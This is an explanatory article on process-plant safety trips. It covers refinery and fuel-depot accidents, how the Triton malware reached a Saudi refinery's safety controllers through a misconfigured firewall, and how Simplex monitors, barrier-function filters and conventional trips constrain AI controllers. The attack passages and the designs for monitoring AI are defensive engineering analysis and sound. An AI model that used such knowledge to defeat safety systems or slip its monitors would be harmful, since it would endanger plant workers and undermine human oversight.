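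In 1992 OSHA cited a similar drum elsewhere in the refinery as unsafe, but withdrew the citation in a settlement with Amoco, which then owned the site. Amoco replaced this unit's drum in 1997 with similar equipment and did not connect it to a flare. In 2002, three years after BP merged with Amoco, engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it large enough to serve this unit too. The refinery manager chose the smaller pipe, which saved $150,000.

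False readings had likewise hidden the rising liquid before the Milford Haven explosion, and HSE's report on it had also recommended an automatic device to prevent towers from overfilling.

A safety review at Texas City had concluded that an overfill was not credible because the level transmitter and alarm would prevent it. Yet BP did not put those instruments on its list of critical equipment, and the CSB found no record of maintenance on the transmitter in the five years before the accident. The review relied on a protection layer that no one was responsible for maintaining. BP did not plan to apply layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to the unit until 2008.

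The CSB blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at every level of BP, including budget cuts and a reliance on low injury rates as evidence that the plant was safe. OSHA found 301 violations of the most serious kind, and BP paid a $21 million fine, the largest OSHA had ever issued. In December 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during a start-up after a newly installed level transmitter failed.

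### Thirty-four incidents sorted by cause

Investigators studied Buncefield and Texas City because of the damage they caused. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) looks at a wider set of control system failures and assigns each to the stage of the system's life at which its main cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentage of the 34 incidents assigned to each stage, and the table's incident counts are calculated from those percentages.

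| Stage at which the main cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A specification states what a system has to do and how reliably, before anyone designs it. Texas City had no requirement for an automatic high-level shutdown, so well-made equipment could not have corrected the omission. In 65% of the incidents, the main cause arose during specification, design or installation, before the system started work.

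Even if HSE had picked its 34 incidents at random, the true share caused by specification errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. But HSE chose them to raise awareness, using case studies in which people could have prevented obvious defects. They therefore probably include a larger share of avoidable mistakes, and a smaller share of unlucky hardware failures, than control system failures in general.

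The incidents are also old. HSE left the analysis unchanged from the 1995 first edition, so it covers none of the equipment installed since then. HSE argued in 2003 that the lessons still applied despite advances in technology. That seems right for specification errors, because a newer controller will still carry out a wrong requirement. The percentages are less likely to hold, because modern equipment has more software and more connections to other systems, which may have increased the share of failures caused by later changes.

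Choosing a single main cause for each incident also involves judgement. The Buncefield accident could reasonably go in any of four rows of the table. The switch had an unnecessary position that disabled it, which was a design fault. Motherwell installed it without a padlock, technicians left the lever unsecured after tests, and the site did not review the new switch as a change to safety equipment.

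The study covers control systems in general as well as safety systems, and its categories do not record whether one fault disabled several safeguards, so it cannot show how often independence failed. But it supports spending more effort on the specification than a calculation of hardware failures would suggest.

### Trips that worked leave no accident report

Accident reports give a distorted picture of how reliable trips are. Suppose 1,000 demands occur on tanks with a trip whose PFD is 0.01, and 100 occur on tanks without one. The trips prevent 990 overfills. The other 10 demands on those tanks become accidents, as do all 100 on the tanks without a trip.

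None of the 110 accident reports would describe a trip that worked, even though the trips stopped 99% of the overfills on tanks that had them. The reports would also show that the trip was missing in 91% of accidents, though only 9% of demands occurred on tanks without one. Accident reports can show how a safeguard failed, but calculating its failure rate also requires a count of the times it worked.

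The same bias affects any count of the causes at Buncefield and Texas City. The clearest failure of independence in the equipment was at Buncefield, where three alarms depended on one gauge. The separate switch there failed because of its design and how people installed and tested it. At Texas City there was no trip, and nobody had repaired the second alarm. Across both accidents, missing, badly specified and poorly maintained safeguards account for more of what went wrong than shared equipment does, but two cases are too few to tell whether the same is true of industry as a whole.

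A single contractor or neglected repair can disable instruments that share no wires. An investigator might record this as either poor maintenance or a loss of independence, but it is both, and the instruments' failure probabilities cannot be multiplied as if the failures were independent.

Test records avoid part of the bias, because plants test their trips whether or not an accident has happened. Each year, Norway's offshore safety regulator publishes the share of shutdown valves that fail their tests, and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF publishes reliability data for safety equipment. Designers can check their assumed failure rates against such figures.

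The share of devices that fail a test can't be compared directly with the PFD, because it is about twice the average PFD. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ and tests are a time T apart, that share is about λT. For the example tank's valve, λT was 0.013, so 13 valves in 1,000 should fail their yearly test. If 40 failed instead, the valve's PFD would be about 0.02, and the trip would miss its target of 0.01 however good its sensor and logic were.

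A single depot has too few valves to reveal this. Ten valves like the one in the example would average one failed test about every eight years, so two failures in a year could be bad luck or a sign of a serious problem. Companies therefore have to pool results from valves that differ in age, design and the fluids they handle. The resulting average may be accurate for the industry but wrong for a valve that handles unusually dirty fluid.

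Equipment can also pass a test and still not work when needed. At Buncefield, raising the lever set off the alarm circuit, so the switch would have passed its test even if the technician then left it disabled. At Texas City, technicians tested the blowdown drum's high-level alarm every six months, commonly by pushing its float up with a metal rod. After the accident, CSB discovered that the float had a hole in it and was full of liquid, but the alarm could still pass this test. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid level in the float's chamber instead, which would have shown that the float no longer floated.

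## When someone attacks the safety system

The petrol overflow at Buncefield was an accident. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) describes accidental failures like this, in which equipment wears out or people make mistakes. It does not measure how likely a trip is to fail when someone is trying to make it fail.

### Why multiplying no longer works

The example petrol tank has a serious accident only about once in 111,000 years, because its controls, alarm and trip rarely fail together by chance. An intruder who can change the programs of both the basic process control system (BPCS) and the safety instrumented system (SIS) can make all three fail at the same time.

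Suppose this happens once in 1,000 years, and that the chance of ignition with people nearby is still 0.1:

0.001 per year × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years.

That is about 11 times as often as the accidental route and ten times the company's target. Extra sensors and valves would barely change this frequency, because they all depend on one logic unit, and a single change to its program disables them.

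An attacker can also choose the timing. A proof test on Monday can't detect a change that someone makes to the program on Tuesday. An accident requires a demand and a hidden fault to coincide by chance, but an attacker can both disable the trip and create the demand, during a large delivery or when few staff are on site.

Separation still helps, because an intruder who has to break into two systems needs more skill and time and is more likely to be noticed. But multiplying the chances of breaking into each system would underestimate the chance of breaking into both. If one intruder in ten could get into the BPCS and one in ten into the SIS, probably far more than one in 100 could get into both, because the skills that work on one system would help with the other.

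*Cyber LOPA* (2020) extends layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to attacks by including security failures of the BPCS and the SIS alongside their physical failures. An attack on one system can reach the other over the data link between them, which violates LOPA's assumption that the two fail independently.

Finding numbers to put in is harder. Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, point out that there is no database of frequencies for cyber events like there is for equipment faults. They argue that analysts can still assess security risk by considering who might attack and what weaknesses an attacker could use, then ranking the scenarios against each other. A company can use the ranking to decide what to fix first, but not to confirm that an attack on the tank is rarer than once in 100,000 years. A safety integrity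 level (SIL) can't confirm this either, and Cusimano and Gale say it does not make an SIS immune to attack.

### A Saudi refinery in 2017

At 19:43 on 4 August 2017, safety controllers shut down part of a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The engineers in the control room could see nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant, according to E&E News. Investigators later found malicious software, now known as Triton or Trisis, in the safety system. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the first publicly reported malware to target an SIS.

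E&E News and Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) identify the site as Petro Rabigh. The US indictment does not name the site, but the British government has said it was in Saudi Arabia, according to Hart Energy.

The intruders had compromised at least six Schneider Electric safety controllers. They had also reached the plant's control system, so they could have created a dangerous condition and disabled the response to it. An investigator, Julian Gutmanis, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide and explosions. None of this happened. The intruders' ultimate aim is unknown, but E&E News's sources believe the plan was to stay hidden and wait.

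The plant shut down because the attack went wrong. Each controller has redundant processors that check one another. The processors failed this check after the intruders interfered with the code, so the controllers moved the plant to a safe state. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the complex was shut down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

This was a success for fail-safe design, since the controllers stopped the plant without anyone identifying the cause. But it is weak evidence that safety controllers can resist attack, because the intruders revealed themselves by mistake. More careful intruders might have left the plant running with a safety system that no longer worked.

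They had already made one such mistake on 2 June, when a safety controller tripped for no apparent reason. Schneider Electric's specialists tested it on site and in their laboratory, found nothing very unusual and attributed the trip to a mechanical fault. The plant restarted after a week, and the intruders remained inside for two more months. Most unexplained trips do come from faulty equipment, so it was natural to look for a broken part, but the same habit helps attackers go unnoticed. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to consider an attack when they deal with system faults.

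The safety controllers were separate pieces of equipment, but they could be reached from the company's other computers. Jeffries and colleagues conclude that the company had not properly segmented its safety network and had left the SIS open to programming. E&E News reports that a poorly configured firewall let the intruders into the office computers, from which they could reach the networks that housed the safety systems.

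In 2018 the security company FireEye linked the attack to TsNIIKhM, a state research institute in Moscow. FireEye said it had no specific evidence that the institute had, or had not, developed the software itself. RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reports that the US Treasury sanctioned the institute in October 2020, calling it "connected to the destructive Triton malware".

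In March 2022 the US government unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, he and others designed the malware to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared normal. The indictment also alleges that in 2018 they tried and failed to break into a US company that owned similar refineries. These are allegations, and Gladkikh is presumed innocent. Also in March 2022, the FBI warned that someone could design a similar attack against other safety systems, according to Industrial Cyber's *Re-emergence of TRITON malware elevates threat levels at critical energy infrastructure installations*.

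### Attacks reported in 2025 and 2026

Attacks that do physical harm are still rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection against them, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

One of the more serious attacks came on 29 December 2025, when intruders disabled controllers at a Polish plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. A turbine and the water treatment system stopped for a time. iefimerida's *Χάκερ πήραν τον έλεγχο εργοστασίου παραγωγής ενέργειας στην Πολωνία*, a Greek news report on the findings of Poland's cyber security response team, says the plant first blamed a maintenance crew.

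In another case, an intruder changed valve settings in the refrigeration system of an Israeli food producer, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. This was one of about 40 incidents that the security company Kaspersky listed for the second quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The list also includes malware that was aimed at Israeli water plants but failed because of an error in its code.

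None of these accounts describes an intruder altering an SIS, so the 2017 attack still appears to be the only well-documented case. Other cases may have gone unrecognised. Staff took both the first trip in Saudi Arabia and the Polish shutdown for ordinary faults, and an intruder who only waits in a safety system causes no shutdown for them to investigate.

Survey results suggest that the problem is growing. The SANS Institute, a security training company, polled nearly 700 professionals in 2026. The share whose organisations had recorded an incident in the past year rose from 22% to 34%, and the share reporting an incident that affected safety rose from 8% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). "Affected safety" covers much more than attacks on an SIS, and better detection could explain part of the increase.

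Help Net Security argues that physical attacks have stayed rare because few attackers understand the machinery well enough to break it. That barrier may be getting lower. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that in 2025 the security company Dragos found several groups studying how control loops work. In August 2026 US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers. According to ITPro's *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'*, the agencies said the scripts greatly reduce the time and expertise an attack needs, and listed safety incidents among the possible results.

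### Security rules for a safety system

IEC had added security requirements to IEC 61511 the year before the attack. Clause 8.2.4 of the 2016 edition requires a security risk assessment of the SIS and every device connected to it, which can include a technician's laptop. The company has to describe the threats, the weaknesses they could exploit, the possible consequences and how likely they are. It then decides what further protection it needs. exida's *How Secure Is Your Safety Instrumented System SIS* says the threats include intentional attacks on hardware and application programs. Clause 11.2.12 requires a design with the necessary resilience against the identified risks.

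Cusimano and Gale, whose employer carries out such assessments, recommend starting from the plant's existing hazard study. The team picks an accident that the SIS should prevent, such as the overfilled tank, and asks who could cause it and how. Cusimano and Gale consider questionnaires inadequate and want someone to visit the site and trace the connections. At the refinery, inspecting the firewall could have revealed the way in, even though a drawing of the networks might well have shown the safety system as separate.

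For the design, companies can use IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Under these standards, companies divide equipment into zones, each with its own security target, and control the connections between zones, called conduits. At the fuel depot, the trip's logic could form one zone and the BPCS another, with a single conduit carrying level readings to the operators' screens.

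How well this works depends on how the two systems are arranged. If control and safety have separate logic units on a common network, the SIS can have its own zone behind a firewall, according to The 61508 Association. If they run in the same logic unit, they have to share a zone. A shared engineering workstation is awkward in either case because it belongs to both systems.

Zones also can't block traffic that the plant needs. Engineers have to be able to program the SIS, so the firewall must allow a route for their commands, and an intruder using an engineer's computer can send commands by the same route. *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, makes this point about industrial controllers in general.

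A physical lock addresses that weakness, because an intruder in another country can't turn a key. The controllers in Saudi Arabia had a key switch with a "program" position, and the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that someone had left in that position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises removing the key and keeping it secure, and setting the operators' screens to show an alarm whenever the switch is in the program position. Using the lock means an engineer has to walk to the cabinet for every change, which is presumably why people leave the switch in the program position. Like the padlock missing from the Buncefield switch, the key protects a plant only if staff know why it matters. It protects best when its position physically blocks new programs. If software reads the key's position, the lock is only as trustworthy as that software.

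According to IEC, the planned third edition of IEC 61508, the general safety standard, will set binding requirements on malevolent action only for the hazard and risk analysis. For the rest, it refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security, and to IEC's technical report *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* on using the safety and security standards together.

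This division is defensible because attack methods change faster than a standard that has gone 16 years without a revision, and two sets of security rules could contradict each other. But a supplier could meet all of IEC 61508's detailed design requirements and still sell a controller that is easy to attack. The two disciplines also conflict, because security specialists want to install software updates quickly, whereas safety engineers want to retest a system after any change.

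### Protection that software cannot alter

Jeffries and colleagues recommend keeping some protection out of reach of any program. Their examples include pressure relief valves, walls to contain spills, and trips built from relays, which are electrically operated switches. In a relay trip, the wiring itself carries out the logic. A high-level switch on the tank could break the circuit that holds the shut-off valve open, with no computer in between.

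| Protection | What a network intruder can change | How the plant changes it | What it reveals about its own faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Nothing, because a spring sets the opening pressure | A technician adjusts or replaces the valve | Usually nothing until a test |
| Relay trip | Nothing in the logic | A technician rewires and retests it | Little, though many faults cause a trip |
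| Programmable trip | Potentially any limit or action | An engineer edits the program and retests it | Many faults, through continuous self-checks |

A relief valve responds only to pressure, so it can't stop a petrol tank from overfilling. A relay trip is easy to build for one level and one valve but becomes unwieldy when the safe limit depends on several measurements, or when a start-up needs a timed override. Its sensor can also expose it to tampering through software, because many modern sensors have settings that a technician can change digitally, and an intruder might be able to change them too.

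Losing the diagnostics makes accidental failure more likely. Suppose a programmable system moves the tank's shut-off valve slightly every month to check that it hasn't seized, and this finds half of the valve's hidden faults. The trip's PFD then falls from 0.0090 to 0.0060, so the programmable trip is a third less likely to fail if only accidental failures count.

Now add the intruder who defeats everything programmable once in 1,000 years. With the relay trip, the intruder can still overfill the tank past the alarm, but the trip fails only nine times in 1,000:

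relay trip: 0.000009 + 0.001 × 0.009 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00001 per year

programmable trip: 0.000006 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0001 per year.

The relay trip is now about ten times safer. The two are equally safe if such an attack happens about once in 33,000 years, and the programmable trip is safer only if attacks are rarer than that. No one can say whether they are, but on a simple tank the risk of attack has to be very small before better diagnostics outweigh it. On a reactor with dozens of interacting limits, a relay system could contain more design mistakes than a program, and the programmable trip might be safer.

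A plant can use programmable trips for most hazards and add a relief valve or relay trip for the few accidents it most needs to prevent. People can defeat these added devices too, by closing a valve beneath the relief valve or bridging the relay with a wire, but they have to be on site and can do it at only one plant at a time.

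## Conventional trips around AI-controlled equipment

A relay trip closes the petrol tank's valve at 19.5 m, whether the level rose that far because of a stuck gauge, an intruder or a badly trained AI controller. A plant could therefore use AI cautiously by letting it do some of the work of the basic process control system (BPCS) while keeping a conventional safety instrumented system (SIS). Nobody would then have to prove that the AI will never overfill the tank, just as nobody had to prove this about the ordinary controller.

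### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on AI and functional safety by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC, gives guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report says that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it.

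The technical report sorts AI by usage level, which describes the AI's role in relation to the safety function. The examples here apply the levels to the petrol tank:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to close the shut-off valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to make its decisions | A program looks for faults in the trip's level sensor |
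| B1, B2 | A tool for developing the safety system | A language model drafts the trip's logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A controller changes how often the level reaches the trip point |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A program forecasts petrol sales from a copy of the tank readings |

It also sorts AI into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I using existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but other methods, such as additional testing, can cover the rest. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. Deep neural networks usually fall into class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them can be class I.

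The class matters at levels A to C. At level D, existing methods apply whatever the class, because the safety argument relies on the trip and not on how the AI reaches its decisions. The AI may keep learning while in service, which the other levels don't allow. Level D does require enough separation to keep the AI from affecting the trip, so an AI system that can change the trip's program would not qualify.

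A controller fits level D awkwardly even if it has no access to the trip, because it affects how often the tank needs the trip. The technical report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate. On a strict reading, a class III controller would therefore fall under level C, where no adequate methods exist for it. Existing practice supports a more lenient reading, since conventional controllers also cause demands and IEC 61511 handles this by setting a minimum failure rate that a company must assume for them. But the company still needs a believable failure rate for the AI.

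A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft in April 2026. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for its second part includes conventional safety functions that protect systems using AI. A joint group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists is writing it. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains application examples. Voting and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

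### A trip to a safe state

The simplest design leaves the tank's trip unchanged. The AI reads the gauge and moves the control valve, and the trip still closes the shut-off valve at 19.5 m, whatever command the AI is sending. The AI must have no way to reset the trip, bypass it or edit its program.

Designers have to recheck the response time using the fastest rise in level that the pipes and pumps allow, because the AI may fill the tank faster than the old controller did. If the AI can speed up the pumps until the level rises 2.4 m an hour instead of 1 m, the trip has 12.5 minutes to respond instead of 30. A physical limit on the pumps would restore the margin without requiring designers to predict what the AI will do.

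A trip can protect against a danger with an unforeseen cause, but only if the plant's designers chose to measure that danger. Suppose an AI controller learns to save energy by running a reactor slightly cooler. The ingredients then react more slowly and accumulate, and they could later react all at once. A high-temperature trip would not activate while they accumulated, and might then activate too late. The company therefore has to repeat its hazard study for the full range of conditions the AI can create, or restrict the AI to the range already studied.

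The demand rate also affects how much protection the trip gives. In the earlier calculation, the controls failed dangerously 0.1 times a year, and a serious accident was expected once in 111,000 years. If an AI controller failed ten times as often, an accident would be expected about once in 11,000 years, nine times as often as the company's target.

There is a limit to how bad this can get. Imagine a controller that drives the level to the trip point every day. The trip closes the valve each time until it develops a fault, and the tank overflows soon afterwards. Overflows then happen about as often as the trip breaks, which is 0.018 times a year. With a 0.1 chance of ignition while people are nearby, the accident rate is

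0.018 per year × 0.1 = 0.0018 per year, or about once in 560 years.

The trip therefore limits the accident rate however bad the controller is, provided the extra closures don't wear out the valve faster. That limit is 180 times the target, so a trip cannot make an arbitrarily bad controller acceptable. A company would notice daily trips and presumably remove the controller, but a controller that causes one extra demand a year is harder to spot. Frequent trips also give staff a reason to bypass the system, as false trips do.

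### Switching to a simpler controller

Stopping everything can be dangerous in a reactor that gives off heat, because the cooling has to continue. The Simplex architecture deals with such cases by switching from a complicated controller to a simple one that engineers trust.

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex as a way to try new software in a running factory. In one anecdote from the paper, a research department had found better settings for a process, but the plant never used them. The last change to the control program had stopped the whole process, and the line manager did not want to risk another. With Simplex, the old program would have taken over if the new one failed.

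*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the same idea to deep learning. The design has a high-performance controller without any guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. On the reactor, they would work like this:

1. The AI proposes a command, such as adding more feed.
2. The monitor predicts the state the reactor would be in after that command.
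3. If the simple controller could still bring the reactor back from that state, the command goes ahead.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha says that the monitor always rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other. It does not judge whether a command is good, which may be impossible to determine.

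Suppose the reactor must stay below 120 °C, and the simple controller's response is full cooling, which lowers the rate of heating by 1 °C per minute every minute. If the temperature is T and rising at v °C per minute, it stops rising after v minutes, by which time it has gone up another v²/2 degrees. The reactor is recoverable as long as

T + v²/2 ≤ 120.

At 2 °C per minute the monitor has to switch by 118 °C, and at 4 °C per minute by 112 °C. A fixed temperature limit would trigger the switch either too late during fast heating or earlier than necessary during slow heating. If the cooling were half as strong, the limits would fall to 116 °C and 104 °C. The AI would then have less freedom, even though it had not changed, because its freedom depends on which conditions the simple controller can recover from.

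One objection to safety limits is that they cancel the benefit of AI. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this by giving the system several simple back-up controllers and calculating which states each can recover from under current conditions. Their design kept a mobile robot safe as it followed a path, despite deliberately injected faults. It also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. Adding back-up controllers gives the AI more freedom to act, but engineers have to verify each controller and the rules for choosing between them.

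Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a large-scale precedent. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. Neither controller was a neural network, but the argument does not depend on the type of software in the complex controller. Sha also applies it to a patient who controls a morphine pump, because no one can verify the patient's behavior either.

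According to Sha, independence in Simplex requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, that the simple controller runs in time, and that it works despite every fault the design allows for. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that the purpose is to restrict the AI's authority without verifying the AI itself. On the reactor, a temperature sensor shared by the AI and the monitor would undermine their independence, because both could act on the same false reading.

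Switching to the safe controller too often is a lesser problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design in which the safe controller passes information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary switches. The paper's own design lets the learned and safety-critical parts of a system cooperate in interpreting sensor data. Such exchanges need the same care as a data link between a BPCS and an SIS.

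### Filtering the AI's commands

A filter leaves the AI in charge and changes only the commands that would bring the plant too close to danger. Engineers often build one from a control barrier function. This is a function h of the plant's state x that is positive or zero in every safe state and negative in every other. The safe set is therefore all states with

h(x) ≥ 0.

The filter allows a command only if it satisfies

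dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. Even if the AI always pushes as hard as the filter allows, the margin after a time t is h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

On the petrol tank, suppose the filter should keep the level L at or below 19 m, well short of the trip point. Then h = 19 − L. When the level rises, h falls at the same speed, so the condition becomes

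dL/dt ≤ α(19 − L).

With α = 1 per hour and a pipeline that can raise the level by at most 1 m an hour, the filter allows these rates:

| Level | Margin h | Fastest rise allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 m | 2 m | 1 m per hour, the pipeline's own limit |
| 18 m | 1 m | 1 m per hour |
| 18.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m per hour |
| 18.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m per hour |
| 19 m | 0 m | 0 |

At 18.5 m, the filter passes an AI command of 0.3 m an hour unchanged, but reduces a command of 1 m an hour to 0.5 m an hour, the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

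Filling from 18 m to 18.5 m takes at least 42 minutes with the filter, compared with 30 without it. With α = 4 per hour, the filter would not intervene until 18.75 m, so the delivery to 18.5 m would lose no time. But the valve would have to slow the flow more sharply near the limit, so it would need to respond faster.

Cruder limits slow deliveries much more than the barrier function does. A fixed cap of 0.5 m an hour would protect the tank no better and would double the length of every full-speed delivery. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that simple limits on an AI component's output can make the component behave just like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. It recommends limits that restrict safe behaviour as little as possible, and mentions barrier functions as a way to find them for plants that respond with a delay.

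A more serious objection is that the filter relies on a model of the plant to predict how a command will change h, and that model can be wrong. If the pipeline delivers 1.6 times the flow the model assumes, the level approaches 19 m faster, but the permitted flow still falls to zero there, so the tank is safe. But if the valve leaks when closed, the level slowly rises past 19 m, and if the gauge sticks at 18 m, the filter keeps calculating a margin of 1 m and never restricts the flow. The separate trip at 19.5 m handles both the leak and the stuck gauge because it has its own sensor and valve and uses no model of the flow.

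The tank is also unusually simple, since closing one valve is always enough to stop the level rising. In general, engineers have to find a set of safe states that the equipment can stay inside with its limited power. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the main challenge, and says a valid barrier function is easy to use by comparison once it is known.

When engineers cannot write down a model, they can try to learn one from data, with mixed results. In simulations described in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a safety filter using a learned model kept a small drone above its minimum safety margin. On two simulated running and walking machines, the filter never enforced the speed limits, and the machines stayed far over them throughout training. A measure of the learned model's error predicted which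 systems the filter would fail on, so a company could have discovered the problem beforehand.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara, 2025) trains the filter to avoid unfamiliar states as well as dangerous ones, since a learned filter is unreliable where it had no data. The method did better than existing ones in experiments, with little loss of performance. This reduces the dependence on the model but does not remove it, because the filter also has to learn from data which states are unfamiliar. Filters can also make commands switch rapidly between values, according to Jäger and colleagues, which would wear a real valve.

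A filter therefore seems best suited to the control side of the plant, where it can reduce the number of demands on the trip. There should still be a trip beyond the filter, because a trip requires far less knowledge of the process and so relies on fewer assumptions that could be wrong.

### A distillation column in Japan

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber ingredients in Yokkaichi, Japan. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, and operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The automation company Yokogawa replaced those manual adjustments with a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to maximise a score.

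Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report of a 2026 talk by an ENEOS manager, describes how ENEOS introduced the AI in stages. The team built a simulator from plant data, and the AI learned on it by trial and error. Engineers then checked the AI's actions and trained it further if they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy saving. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI controlled the valves directly only after that.

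Fixed rules limit the AI model's commands, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stay active. Operators can stop the model and return to conventional control. The ENEOS manager said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

In its first continuous test, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the column for 840 hours without an operator taking over or any product failing its specification. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control over about a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. By 2026 the AI had been in use for more than four years, through regular maintenance shutdowns, and the company had attributed no problems to the model.

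This is evidence against the claim that limits cancel the benefit, at least for this column. The saving probably came from adjusting two valves more skilfully, which does not require running close to a dangerous limit. A company that wanted AI to push a reactor to its maximum output would find the limits more restrictive. The 40% saving is relative to manual control, so another automatic method might have achieved some of it.

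The record is weaker evidence about safety. Both accounts come from companies with an interest in the result, and Yokogawa sponsored the conference coverage. Neither account includes the number of times the rules, alarms or interlocks had to act, which a risk calculation needs. Even if the AI caused no dangerous failures in four years, its true rate of dangerous failure could be as high as 0.75 a year at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1 a year would take about 30 years of operation without a failure, or a shorter period if several similar columns were included. Until then, a cautious analyst would assume that an AI controller places more demands on the trip than a conventional controller does, and would specify a more reliable trip.

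### Advice, vision and language models

AI can also help avoid a trip by warning people earlier. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) designed such a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks into a closed space, one model estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds. Operators can then act before the hydrogen reaches about 4% in air, the level at which it can burn. At that level, a separate emergency shutdown run by conventional logic closes the valves and stops the pumps.

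Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI as usage level D. On an open dataset of hydrogen releases in a rectangular channel, its average error was 0.052 grams per second for the leak rate and about 0.018 for the concentration, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. If the concentration is a fraction of the air by volume, an error of 0.018 is nearly half of the 4% threshold. Forecasts with errors that large could prompt a useful early response, but they would be a poor basis for the shutdown itself.

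In this design, the AI and the shutdown can use the same sensors. This is less dangerous than sharing a sensor between a controller and its trip, because a faulty hydrogen sensor does not cause a leak. But a sensor that reads too low could prevent both the early warning and the shutdown, so the two are not fully independent. Operators might also delay a manual shutdown because the forecast looks reassuring.

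Government advice on AI in plants also favours keeping conventional safeguards. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and cyber security agencies from Australia and five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

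The guidance is less strict about control. The agencies ask companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They say every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control at set thresholds, and that companies should add the AI's new ways of failing to their safety procedures. All of the advice is voluntary. The column at Yokkaichi has many of these protections, but its AI moves valves without anyone approving each change, which is more freedom than the agencies seem to prefer.

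Physical limits matter more when language models direct robots. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that text filters do not check whether an action is physically safe, and that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. They recommend hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands.

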